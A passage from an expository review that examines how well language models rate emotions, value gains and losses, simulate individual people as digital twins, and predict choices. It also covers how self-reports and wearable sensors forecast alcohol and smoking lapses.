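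The mismatch has other possible explanations. People clicked on a picture of a body, while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Developers also train models not to claim a body. One published principle for training Claude is to choose the answer "least likely to imply that you have a body". A model trained this way might give poor answers about its own sensations but still know where people feel theirs. To test this, researchers could ask models to predict where people would click.

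### Ratings of emotion

Models agree closely with people when they only have to rate how happy or frightening a word or picture is. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same rating tasks that large groups of people had done. For a standard list of words, GPT-4o's ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, and its ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.90.

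Agreement was weakest on arousal, meaning how excited or calm something makes a person feel, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.81 across models and sets of material. People also disagree with one another about arousal. In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, all four models' arousal ratings matched individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings matched one another. The weaker agreement therefore may not mean that models lack bodily knowledge, even though excitement involves the body more obviously than pleasantness does.

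When Ogg and colleagues ran each model twenty times, as if it were twenty participants, its ratings for each item also varied consistently less than people's. A model can therefore be right about how frightening most people find snakes and still underestimate how many people like them.

### Feelings about gains and losses

It is harder to say how strongly someone will feel about a particular event. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how wins and losses of between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They based the task on a human study in which people rated gains and losses of the same size about equally strongly.

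Eight of the nine models with post-training rated gains as more intense than equal losses, and the ninth did so for amounts above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at the very top of the scale, but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. The researchers described the ratings with a curve,

feeling = β × (amount)^ρ,

where β sets the overall strength, separately for gains and losses, and ρ sets how quickly the feeling grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, twice the money feels twice as good. A standard estimate from people's choices is 0.88. When the models rated one amount at a time, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, so even small sums produced strong feelings and larger ones added little.

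The ratings depended greatly on how the researchers asked for them. They tested two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in three ways. When each amount came in a separate prompt, ρ was about 0.2, which means the models rated winning £12 as only about 1.6 times as good as winning £1. When the models had access to their own earlier ratings, ρ rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. When they rated all the amounts in one list, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.98, and at the upper end £12 was rated about 11 times as good as £1. In the list, GPT-5 nano no longer rated gains as more intense than losses, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses as slightly more intense.

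The models also chose between gambles and certain amounts. People usually show loss aversion, meaning a loss influences their choices more than an equal gain. A standard estimate for people is 2.25, so losing £10 weighs about as much as winning £22.50. Estimates for the models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, so losing £10 weighed about as much as winning between £8.80 and £15.90. A model that expected people to choose as it does would overestimate how many would accept a fair coin toss to win or lose £10.

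Most of the models that Nahum and colleagues tested for motivation reacted more to a threatened loss than to a promised gain, which is closer to the human pattern. The two studies used different models and asked about different things, but together they make it hard to generalize about how models value losses.

The models may react strongly to gains because developers train assistants to be positive. But Marks and Vollberg found the same asymmetry in Llama 3.1 405B without any post-training, although that test used an earlier wording and they treat the result as preliminary. They suggest that the cause may be the training text, since positive words are more common than negative ones across languages. If so, people's writing habits would lead a model to misjudge how strongly they feel. However, the researchers asked each model how it would feel, and leave open whether a model would do better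 if asked about a user's feelings.

### Anger and the cost of punishment

In people, anger can outweigh self-interest. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Outraged AI* with a game in which one player divides 30 points between himself and another. An observer with 10 points then decides whether to give up between zero and nine of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The researchers compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated participants based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the main version, participants also reported how pleasant and intense their feelings were after seeing the division and again after deciding.

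People punished more as the division became less fair, and they punished less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more often overall. Their punishment rate jumped as soon as the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high after that. The cost of punishing affected most models less than it affected people.

Emotion was also more closely related to punishment in three of the four models than in people. After controlling for cost, the correlation between pleasant feelings and punishing an unfair division was −0.19 in people, −0.44 in DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 in o3-mini. As punishment became more expensive, the influence of emotion weakened in people but grew stronger in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason at length before answering.

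To test whether reporting emotions affected the decisions, Liu and colleagues left out the reports for some participants. Reporting emotions made people more likely to punish, and the increase was larger in three of the four models. The researchers describe this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. The result shows that reporting an emotion changes the later choice, but that could happen without any emotion inside the model. Once a model has written that it feels very bad about a division, the report is part of the text it continues, and punishment fits that text better than forgiveness.

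There may also be a simple explanation for why the number of points required to punish had little effect on the models' decisions. The models had no use for the points, so giving up nine was no worse for them than giving up one. They could have imitated how people weigh anger against lost points if they had learned it, but their task was to decide for themselves. A more direct test of whether they know how people make that trade would be to ask them what share of people would give up nine points to punish a 16–14 split.

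## Tests of language models as predictors of human choice

A model that rates hunger or anger much as people do may still mispredict what a hungry or angry person will choose. Researchers have therefore begun to compare models' predictions with the choices of real people, sometimes thousands of them. The results range from impressive to barely better than guessing, partly because researchers measure success in different ways.

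### What counts as a good forecast

A forecaster can often be right by giving the same answer for everyone, as with the dieters' lapses. Agreement with the majority therefore measures how well a model predicts what most people want. To test its predictions of what a given person wants, researchers also have to check whether it can pick out the exceptions, such as the few hungry office workers in Amsterdam who took fruit.

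These tests usually correlate a model's predictions with choices across people, one question at a time. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calculates this separately from the correlation across questions for one person. A model can do well on the second measure just by predicting preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as preferring a holiday to a dental filling.

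People do not always repeat their choices, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. Researchers call the best possible accuracy the noise ceiling, and usually estimate it by asking people the same questions again a few weeks later. Many then report a model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people gave the same answer both times.

This estimate is usually a little too low, because both of a person's answers can contain slips. Suppose a woman choosing between two options picks the one she really prefers 85% of the time. If she is asked twice, her answers will agree only about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), but a forecaster who knew her real preference would be right 85% of the time.

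### Choosing between two lives

The most favourable evidence for language models comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" In one story, a folk musician from Tennessee tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers varied each character's income, age at death and year of birth, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health.

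Each participant made six choices, and most came back about four weeks later to make six more. The sample, weighted to resemble the adult population, included 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The researchers gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which either answered immediately or reasoned first.

| Compared with one person's choice | Correlation | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
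| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

The model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, but that does not mean it understood people better than they understand each other. The other participants were choosing for themselves, not trying to predict anyone, and their choices contained more noise. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate from the repeated pairs that people answered as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for GPT-5.4.

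They then used a simple model to estimate how often GPT-5.4 identified the life that most people truly preferred:

λ = r_HM / [√r_HH × √r_MM × (1 − 2m)]

Here r_HM is the correlation between a person's answers and the model's, r_HH is the correlation between a person's two answers to the same pair, and r_MM is the same for the model. The researchers put m, the average share of people who truly prefer the less popular life, at 0.20. The formula gives 0.326 / (0.699 × 0.912 × 0.592), or about 0.86, for immediate answers and 0.92 for answers with reasoning. The standard errors are about 0.12, so the data are compatible with a model that always finds the majority preference, but also with one that finds it only about two-thirds of the time.

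By the same estimates, a forecaster who always knew the majority preference would be right about 71% of the time, only a few points more than GPT-5.4. One who knew each person's own preference could be right about 85% of the time. Most of the possible improvement over GPT-5.4 would therefore come from knowing how people's preferences differ.

#### What a longer life is worth

The researchers also calculated how much income people would give up for other things by dividing each feature's effect on choices by the effect of income. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its answers implied a value for a longer life about 44% higher than people's and a weight on hardship at work about 32% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, though both estimates were imprecise. With reasoning, the value for a longer life was about 126% higher than people's, a statistically significant difference,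 and the weight on hardship was about 75% higher. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at matching people's trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such trade-offs may rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

They also estimated the value of everything else in each of the 28 basic stories, such as family, hobbies and career. The model's immediate answers matched people's valuations closely (R² = 0.84), and differences between stories were as large in the model's valuations as in people's (slope = 1.00). But the order of the stories affected the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

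GPT-5.4 could not have been repeating the study's results, because the researchers collected its answers before they published any of the human data. A research assistant had written the original stories by early November 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, so the stories did not come from a language model. GPT-5.4 presumably drew on what people write about lives in novels, obituaries and online discussions, which is the kind of learning the study set out to test.

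Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals. They gave GPT-5.4 each participant's age, sex and family situation, along with answers to eight questions about attitudes, including how well "I would rather die than live with debilitating pain" described the person. The model's choices changed, but its predictions did not meaningfully improve. With all this information, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered immediately and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first.

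### Simulating people after a long interview

Eight attitudes may be too little information to predict from. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave models far more. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and repeated it two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, different information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would.

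| Source of the prediction | Accuracy on the survey | Share of people's agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

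An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was also a percentage of the rate at which people agreed with their own earlier answers. Such figures make the predictions sound better than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on this scale. The interview and survey answers together added about 17 points.

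That is still a real gain, and it came partly from inference. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work.

The gain disappeared when participants made choices with real money. In five economic games, they decided how much to share, entrust to others or contribute to a group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 given only demographics and 0.29 given the interview and surveys. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. Park and colleagues found that the model tended to overestimate how closely people's choices would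 match those that earn the most money. They suggest that interviews reveal what people value, but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

The participants also took part in five short experiments on topics such as blame and fairness. The best-informed simulations predicted fairly well which experiments would have larger effects, but they exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Nobody tested a bodily state this way. If the same tendency applied to hunger, a model would correctly predict that hungry people choose tastier food more often but greatly overestimate the increase.

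Forecasting a whole population is easier in one respect, because errors about individuals can cancel out. A system can therefore predict how many people hold an opinion without being able to predict which people hold it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a system that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. The system predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5, 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, both Claude models predicted the spread of answers more accurately than the laptop system.

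### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses detailed records of one real person to answer as that person. It is a clear example of a derived model of a person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gathered records for such twins by asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions each, over about two and a half hours. Topics included personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

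In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and gave each person's digital twin the same tasks. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. The main tests used GPT-4.1.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
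| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random answers score well. Giving the model the 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 compared with giving it no information about the person, and did not raise it significantly compared with giving it demographics. The answers helped more with ranking people, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

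Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than those of their human counterparts on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also tended to give sensible or socially acceptable answers. For example, they reported using Netflix and TikTok less than the real people did. If twins make the same mistake about food, they will underestimate how often people break their diets, even when given hundreds of facts about each dieter.

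People often stick with whatever option is already selected, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version, probably because the model had read about the classic one. The new version is the better test of modelling desire in the structural sense.

Park and colleagues' newer results are more encouraging about predicting individuals. Their best-informed simulations matched the person 73% of the time and a simulation with no personal information only 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the uninformed model than to the person. The newer model and the different questions may each explain part of this. It is presumably easier to infer someone's answer to a familiar survey from a long interview about her life than to predict her reaction to a new experiment.

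### A model trained on psychology experiments

Researchers can train a model on the choices of many people instead of giving it more facts about one person. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. Their training data, Psych-101, contain transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. For example, participants gambled, memorised lists or learned which of several options gave the highest rewards.

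The researchers left some participants out of Centaur's training data, then had it predict each of their choices from their earlier ones. Its average penalty, calculated like the training penalty for language models, was about 0.44 per choice, compared with about 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists had built for each experiment. So Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or added an option.

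Binz and colleagues presented this as progress towards a unified theory of human thought. Critics accept much of Centaur's predictive success but dispute its value as a theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) credits the project with putting a huge amount of data into one format, but questions whether predicting behaviour explains it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that hidden regularities in the training data may account for some of Centaur's success. A person who has just chosen the left-hand option eight times will often choose it again, and a system can use that pattern to predict her next choice without representing why she likes the option.

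Other critics tested Centaur outside its usual conditions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always choose the option labelled J. Anyone following it would have pressed J every time. Centaur's predictions got worse, but on some tasks they were still better than those of the specialised models. This suggests that Centaur had partly learned how people answer those tasks regardless of the instructions.

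Centaur performed worse than GPT when Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for their digital twins. They suggest that the older Llama model it is built on or the unfamiliar format may explain this. Psych-101 mostly records what participants saw and did in an experiment, so even a model that fit it perfectly would not show how the same people choose after a night without sleep.

### Designs, hotels and boilers

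Companies often show people several versions of a web page or app and ask which they prefer. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) took 29 such studies, with 2,073 participants and 78 choices between designs, and gave language models the same images and a description of the audience. GPT 4.1 picked the audience's favourite in 53% of the tasks, and GPT 5.2 in 65%. Guessing between two designs would be right 50% of the time.

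GPT 4.1 also tended to spread its simulated votes more evenly than people did, so it missed clear favourites. Lower randomness settings and more detailed descriptions of the participants made little difference. These results call for some caution because the studies averaged about 70 participants each, so a second group of people would sometimes have picked a different favourite too. The researchers also work for or with UXtweak, a company whose platform tests designs on real people. Participants did see the actual designs and not descriptions of them, which is an advantage over the life stories.

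Models have done better when people themselves choose from text. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which 110 people accepted or rejected hotels after reading reviews selected by a computer program, which sometimes chose flattering reviews of bad hotels. Several methods of predicting the players' decisions, with and without a language model, were all between 77.5% and 80.1% accurate. The predictions depended heavily on whether earlier reviews had misled the player, and models that used only the tone of the current review were less useful.

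In *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025) tested how well language models could predict the answers of 561 people in Britain to a survey about home heating. Participants chose between options such as a gas boiler and a heat pump, with different costs and levels of inconvenience. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was 77% accurate, and a person's previous choices were the most useful information to give it. Wang and colleagues still considered the models too inaccurate for practical use. Warmth is a bodily need, but the choices were about equipment and money, and the test did not consider how cold people were when they answered.

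### Reasoning about motives

*MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) has 600 multiple-choice questions about why people in short scenarios act as they do, or what they will do next. The questions cover five kinds of need, from bodily needs such as food and physical activity to self-fulfilment. GPT-4o did best of the 29 models tested, with 80.89% correct. Human annotators agreed with the official answers 93% of the time.

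Ten leading models of the time did best on physical needs, averaging 78.9%, and worst on love and belonging, at 68.3%. Yong and colleagues suggest that people often leave feelings about relationships implicit when they write. If the lack of a body were the main obstacle, one would expect the models to do worst on physical needs.

In one question, a country musician who wants to connect with her audience has been visiting barbecue restaurants across Texas. GPT-4o predicted that she would organise a charity concert, whereas most people expected her to write a song about her visits. As with the digital twins, the prediction was too idealistic. Step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' scores, which the researchers attribute partly to overthinking.

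All the models tested are now old, and other language models helped write the questions. More importantly, the correct answer was the one readers agreed on, not what a real person had done. A model could score perfectly by reproducing what people who aren't hungry believe about hunger, including their mistakes.

### Bodily states and the noise ceiling

| Study | What people chose | Consequences | What they chose from |
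|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | A life | Hypothetical | Written stories |
| Park and colleagues, survey | Answers about attitudes and circumstances | None | Questions |
| Park and colleagues, games | How to divide or invest money | Real money | Rules and amounts |
| Peng and colleagues | Mostly attitudes and intentions | Mostly hypothetical | Mostly descriptions |
| Kuric and colleagues | Designs | Hypothetical | Images of the designs |
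| Shapira and colleagues | Hotels | Outcome within a game | Written reviews |
| Wang and colleagues | Heating systems | Hypothetical | Written descriptions |

None of these studies made people hungry, tired, aroused or uncomfortable and then checked whether a model's forecasts changed correctly. They therefore provide no direct evidence about how well language models predict choices in hot states. Most participants were presumably in ordinary, fairly cold states. Many chose from the same words that the model received, so having a body gave them no extra information about the options. For example, a participant who reads that a character died of cancer at 79 does not feel the character's pain while choosing. A system trained on text should do best under these conditions.

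The usual noise ceiling also hides the effect of the body. When someone answers the same question differently two weeks later, researchers count the change as noise, but the person may have been hungry the first time and full the second.

Suppose the woman with the chocolate accepts a bar 90% of the time when she is hungry and 20% of the time when she is full. Researchers offer her one equally often in each state but do not record which state she is in. Two of her answers will agree only about half the time, so her choices will look almost random. The best forecast that ignores hunger is that she will always accept, which is right 55% of the time. A forecast based on whether she is hungry would be right 85% of the time.

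A model that seems close to the ceiling may therefore be close only to the best prediction possible without knowing the person's state. How much that state matters depends on the choice. In the Hamburg experiment, missing breakfast changed food choices only slightly, and it seems unlikely to change which of two life stories someone prefers.

### Patients who cannot speak

Illness can greatly change what people want, and very ill patients often cannot say what that is. If an unconscious patient has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which people said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and relatives or other representatives guessed their answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them or had discussed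 treatment with them beforehand.

Relatives mispredict a patient's wishes partly because they project their own. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a statistical model to predict the patient's wishes from those of people of similar age, sex and background. Some philosophers object that the patient herself would not count what similar people want as a reason for the decision. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions, which may avoid this objection.

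Relatives' accuracy of 68% does not seem hard to beat, and a language model, unlike a healthy relative, has no wishes of its own to project onto the patient. Park and colleagues' figure of 72.8% for survey answers cannot be compared with the 68%, because the questions were different and had more possible answers. In the digital twin research, 500 answers from each person barely improved predictions of what that person would say in a new situation, so for a decision about life support, an average over similar patients may be nearly as accurate as a model of the individual patient.

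It is also unclear which of a patient's wishes the model should predict. In a 1990 study, Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life. Only 10% of healthy people said yes, compared with 42% of people with cancer. A model trained on what a patient wrote before she became ill might therefore predict what she wanted then rather than what she would want now.

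Peter Ditto and colleagues followed the same older people over time, so differences between sick and healthy people can't explain the results. Shortly after a stay in hospital, participants wanted life-sustaining treatment less than they had before. Several months later, their wishes had largely returned to what they were. A model trained on years of their emails would probably have matched what they said before the illness and months after it, but not just after they left hospital.

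## Supplying a model with bodily states

The language models in those tests had no information about how hungry or tired anyone was. Their errors therefore cannot settle step 3 of the case against them, which is that a system without a body has no other access to how bodily states change what people want. Engineers can give a system information about somebody else's body without giving it a body of its own.

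### Knowing whether someone is hungry

Suppose a man passes a snack trolley every afternoon. He takes something 80% of the time when he is hungry and 30% of the time when he is full, and he is hungry on 40% of afternoons. He therefore takes a snack on half of all afternoons (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3), so a program without information about his hunger will be right half the time, whatever it predicts. A program given that information, which predicts a snack only when he is hungry, will be right on 74% of afternoons (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7).

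A colleague at the next desk has been hungry thousands of times, but unless she knows whether he is hungry today, she will be right only half the time, like the program. If she goes by her own hunger, she will make the same mistake as people in the empathy gap experiments. In practice she may have an advantage because she can see that he skipped lunch or hear his stomach rumble, but someone could type that information about his body into the program.

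Imperfect information helps too. With a hunger sensor that was right 75% of the time, either of them could predict correctly on 62% of afternoons.

The forecaster also needs an accurate estimate of how much hunger changes his choices. Suppose the program is told when he is hungry but has learned from text that hungry people take a snack 95% of the time and full people only 5%. It will still be right on 74% of afternoons. But its average penalty, calculated as it is when training a language model, will be 0.82, compared with 0.57 for a program that has the correct percentages. For a program that ignored hunger and always gave a probability of 50%, the penalty would be only 0.69. So information about someone's hunger can make a model's probabilities worse if the model has learned to exaggerate hunger's effect.

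A defender of step 3 could reply that such information is useless to a system that cannot interpret it. A colleague who hears "I'm starving" can remember being very hungry, while the program has only the words. But in addiction research, some programs forecast relapses without even having the person's words.

### Predicting when people will drink

*Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* (Wyant, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 151 people in Wisconsin who had given up alcohol one to eight weeks earlier. Four times a day for up to three months, the participants answered a few questions on their phones about any drinking, their strongest craving since the last prompt, their mood, and any stress or risky situations. Every morning they also rated how likely they were to drink in the coming week.

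The researchers turned these answers and some background facts into 285 numbers, and trained standard statistical algorithms, none of them language models, to estimate the risk that a participant would drink within a given 24 hours. Craving was recorded only as a number on a scale, and the algorithms had to learn its connection with drinking from other participants' records.

The main measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen period with a lapse gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen period without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the snack example, knowing whether the man is hungry gives an AUROC of 0.74.

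A companion study, *Evaluating cellular communication sensing for lapse risk prediction during early recovery* (Wyant, Yu and Curtin, 2026), used data from 144 people in the same project. Its predictors came from questionnaires given at the start of the project and records of calls and text messages, instead of the daily answers.

| Information about the person | What the model predicted | AUROC |
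|---|---|---|
| Phone records | Drinking the next day | 0.59 |
| Phone records and initial questionnaires | Drinking the next day | 0.67 |
| Initial questionnaires | Drinking the next day | 0.69 |
| Four self-reports a day | Drinking the next day | 0.91 |
| Four self-reports a day | Drinking on a day two weeks later | 0.85 |

The self-reports were evidently very informative, but they covered recent drinking as well as how people felt, and recent drinking contributed more to the predictions than anything else. The AUROC was only 0.78 to 0.79 for a person's first lapse, when there was no earlier lapse to go on. Craving was consistently among the more important predictors, but Wyant and colleagues did not report a model without it, so it is unclear how much accuracy it added.

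The second most important predictor was people's own estimate of whether they would drink. The program's predictions therefore relied partly on forecasts by people with bodies, who may have been drawing on feelings that the other questions didn't cover. The estimate was less than half as important for predictions two weeks ahead.

A model can also have a high AUROC but give inaccurate probabilities. The Brier score measures their accuracy as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a lapse, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Participants drank in only about 7.7% of the periods, so predicting the average risk for every period would score about 0.07. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match how often lapses occurred, the next-day model scored 0.043, much better than this baseline. The two-week model scored 0.063, only slightly better.

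The models also performed worse for some groups. The next-day AUROC was 0.13 lower for the 20 participants who were Hispanic or not white than for the other 131, and the two-week AUROC was about 0.10 lower for women than for men. Women made up half the sample, so the gap between women and men cannot be due to having too few women. Wyant and colleagues suspect that the questions reflect older research on relapse, which mostly left women out. If so, the questions collected plenty of information about women's states but missed some that mattered for prediction.

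One way round such differences is to build a separate model for each person. Pulick, Curtin and Mintz (2025), in *Idiographic Lapse Prediction With State Space Modeling*, did this for 148 people from the same project, using only their morning answers and their record of drinking. A state space model assumes that a person has a hidden state that changes from day to day and can only be observed indirectly. In its simplest form, it has two equations:

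x_(t+1) = A x_t + noise

y_t = C x_t + noise

Here x_t is the hidden state on day *t*, and y_t is what the researchers observe, such as the person's answers and whether she drank. A describes how her state carries over to the next day, and C describes how it affects her answers and behaviour. On average, the personal models predicted lapses better than two standard methods once they had 30 days of data. With only 15 days, they were almost certainly not the best at predicting lapses over the following three or seven days.

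The hidden state plays a similar role to the body's state in the drive equation for rats, except that nobody has measured it or shown that it is bodily. It may be a mixture of craving, mood and circumstances. Even so, a program can use it to represent a person's changing condition, including on days when she gave no answers, without being in that condition itself.

All of these results count against step 3 as a general claim. Programs without bodies gained access to people's changing states and used them to forecast behaviour. But they had that access because people felt their cravings and rated them four times a day.

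### Watches and heart monitors

Sensors could supply bodily information without anyone having to notice or describe it. This matters for addiction because people in early recovery are often poor at recognising their own internal states (Mei, Emery and Eddie, 2026, *Using Passive Sensing to Isolate a Biosignature for Craving*).

In *Supervised machine learning to predict smoking lapses from Ecological Momentary Assessments*, Perski, Kale and colleagues (2024) give the clearest comparison of forecasts with and without sensors. They asked smokers in London to answer questions every waking hour for ten days after quitting, and to wear a Fitbit that recorded their heart rate and steps. Their algorithms predicted whether each person would smoke in the next hour.

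| Test | AUROC, self-reports only | AUROC, self-reports and Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
| New reports, mostly from people in the training data | 0.899 | 0.952 |
| People not in the training data (median) | 0.639 | 0.745 |
| Separate model for each person (median) | 0.855 | 0.983 |

The Fitbit data seem to have helped, but the two columns describe different groups. The analysis of self-reports covered 38 people, and the analysis with Fitbit data covered the 30 of them who wore the device enough. The personal models covered only 15 and 11 people, because the others had too few lapses or too few reports without one. Perski and colleagues also chose which stretch of Fitbit data to use after comparing 36 combinations of algorithm and timing, which may have made the sensors look more useful than they were. In the group model, the five most influential predictors were the same with and without the Fitbit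 data: motivation, confidence, age, whether the person had just lapsed and whether cigarettes were available.

Smoking also affects heart rate, so some of the information the Fitbit added may have reflected a recent cigarette rather than a growing desire for the next one.

The drop from 0.899 to 0.639 for new people matters more than the gain from the sensors. An algorithm trained on someone's other reports can learn how often that person smokes. For a stranger, it has to rely on how cravings and circumstances affect smokers in general, and smokers evidently differ a great deal. A human observer would face the same problem with a stranger.

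Sensors do much worse without self-reports. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) collected Apple Watch and iPhone data from 245 people with depression. They trained algorithms on data from 195 people to detect how the other 50 felt at a given moment. For example, an algorithm had to detect whether someone had answered "not at all" or anything stronger when asked how energetic they felt.

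The AUROC was 0.586 for feeling energetic, 0.567 for feeling motivated and 0.508 for feeling happy. The algorithms predicted answers to 12 of the 15 questions reliably but only slightly better than guessing, which would score 0.5. Sleep was useful for judging energy, and four of the five most informative measurements concerned the previous night. The researchers deliberately gave the algorithms no earlier answers from the people they were judging. They cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which accuracy at predicting mood fell from 78.7% to 59.4% without such personal data.

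Mei and colleagues looked for signs of alcohol craving in the heartbeat. Forty people in their first year of recovery wore a chest monitor for four days and rated their craving 400 times in total. Two measures of how much the time between heartbeats varies were weakly related to craving at the same moment. One was higher during cravings and the other lower, although the two usually rise and fall together, so the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to forecast craving.

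A watch is therefore a poor substitute for asking people how they feel, at least for now. Heart rate rises with anxiety, coffee and climbing stairs, so a reading is hard to interpret without knowing what the person is doing. A doctor who saw only the same readings would also have trouble working out whether the patient wanted a drink, so the difficulty doesn't come from the algorithm's lack of a body.

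### Putting the state in the prompt

A language model can receive the same information as words, but it also needs a way to weight that information. The algorithms for drinking learned the weighting from thousands of recorded outcomes. A language model without such training has to rely on what people write about hunger and craving.

Researchers could test how well it does this by repeating the Hamburg experiment on hunger with a model. They would give it the same pairs of foods and say in the prompt whether the person had just drunk a filling shake or had eaten nothing since the night before. In people, hunger had a small effect. If the model exaggerated that effect as much as the simulations by Park and colleagues typically exaggerated others, it would predict that hunger raises someone's choice of the tastier food from 60% to about 85%, instead of 66%.

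The counting task would be a similar test for fatigue. A model could estimate how many more grids workers would agree to count after 5 grids and after 20, and researchers could compare its estimates with the workers' answers. Either test would need new data that could not have been in the model's training data.

### Agents with simulated needs

Another approach is to give a language model needs of its own. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) describes a system of simulated characters whose words and plans come from a language model. Each character has basic needs, such as hunger, health and energy, as well as emotions and relationships of varying closeness. In experiments, the characters adapted their daily activities and conversations as these variables changed.

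Yiding Wang and colleagues later developed what they call desire-driven autonomy, in which an agent has several desires, including social contact and self-care. The agent proposes activities and chooses the one that best satisfies those desires, without anyone setting it a task. They judged it partly by whether its days looked coherent and reasonable, and it did better than other language-model agents.

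Producing a believable day is a much weaker test of a simulated character than correctly predicting what people do. A character that goes to bed when its energy is low will seem human to almost any judge. Real people also often stay up too late watching television, though a judge may find that less reasonable. If the designer and the judge share the same mistaken idea of hunger, the character will look realistic but behave differently from a hungry person. To check for this, researchers would have to measure how hunger or fatigue changes people's choices and whether the characters' choices change by the same amount.

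### Machines that regulate themselves

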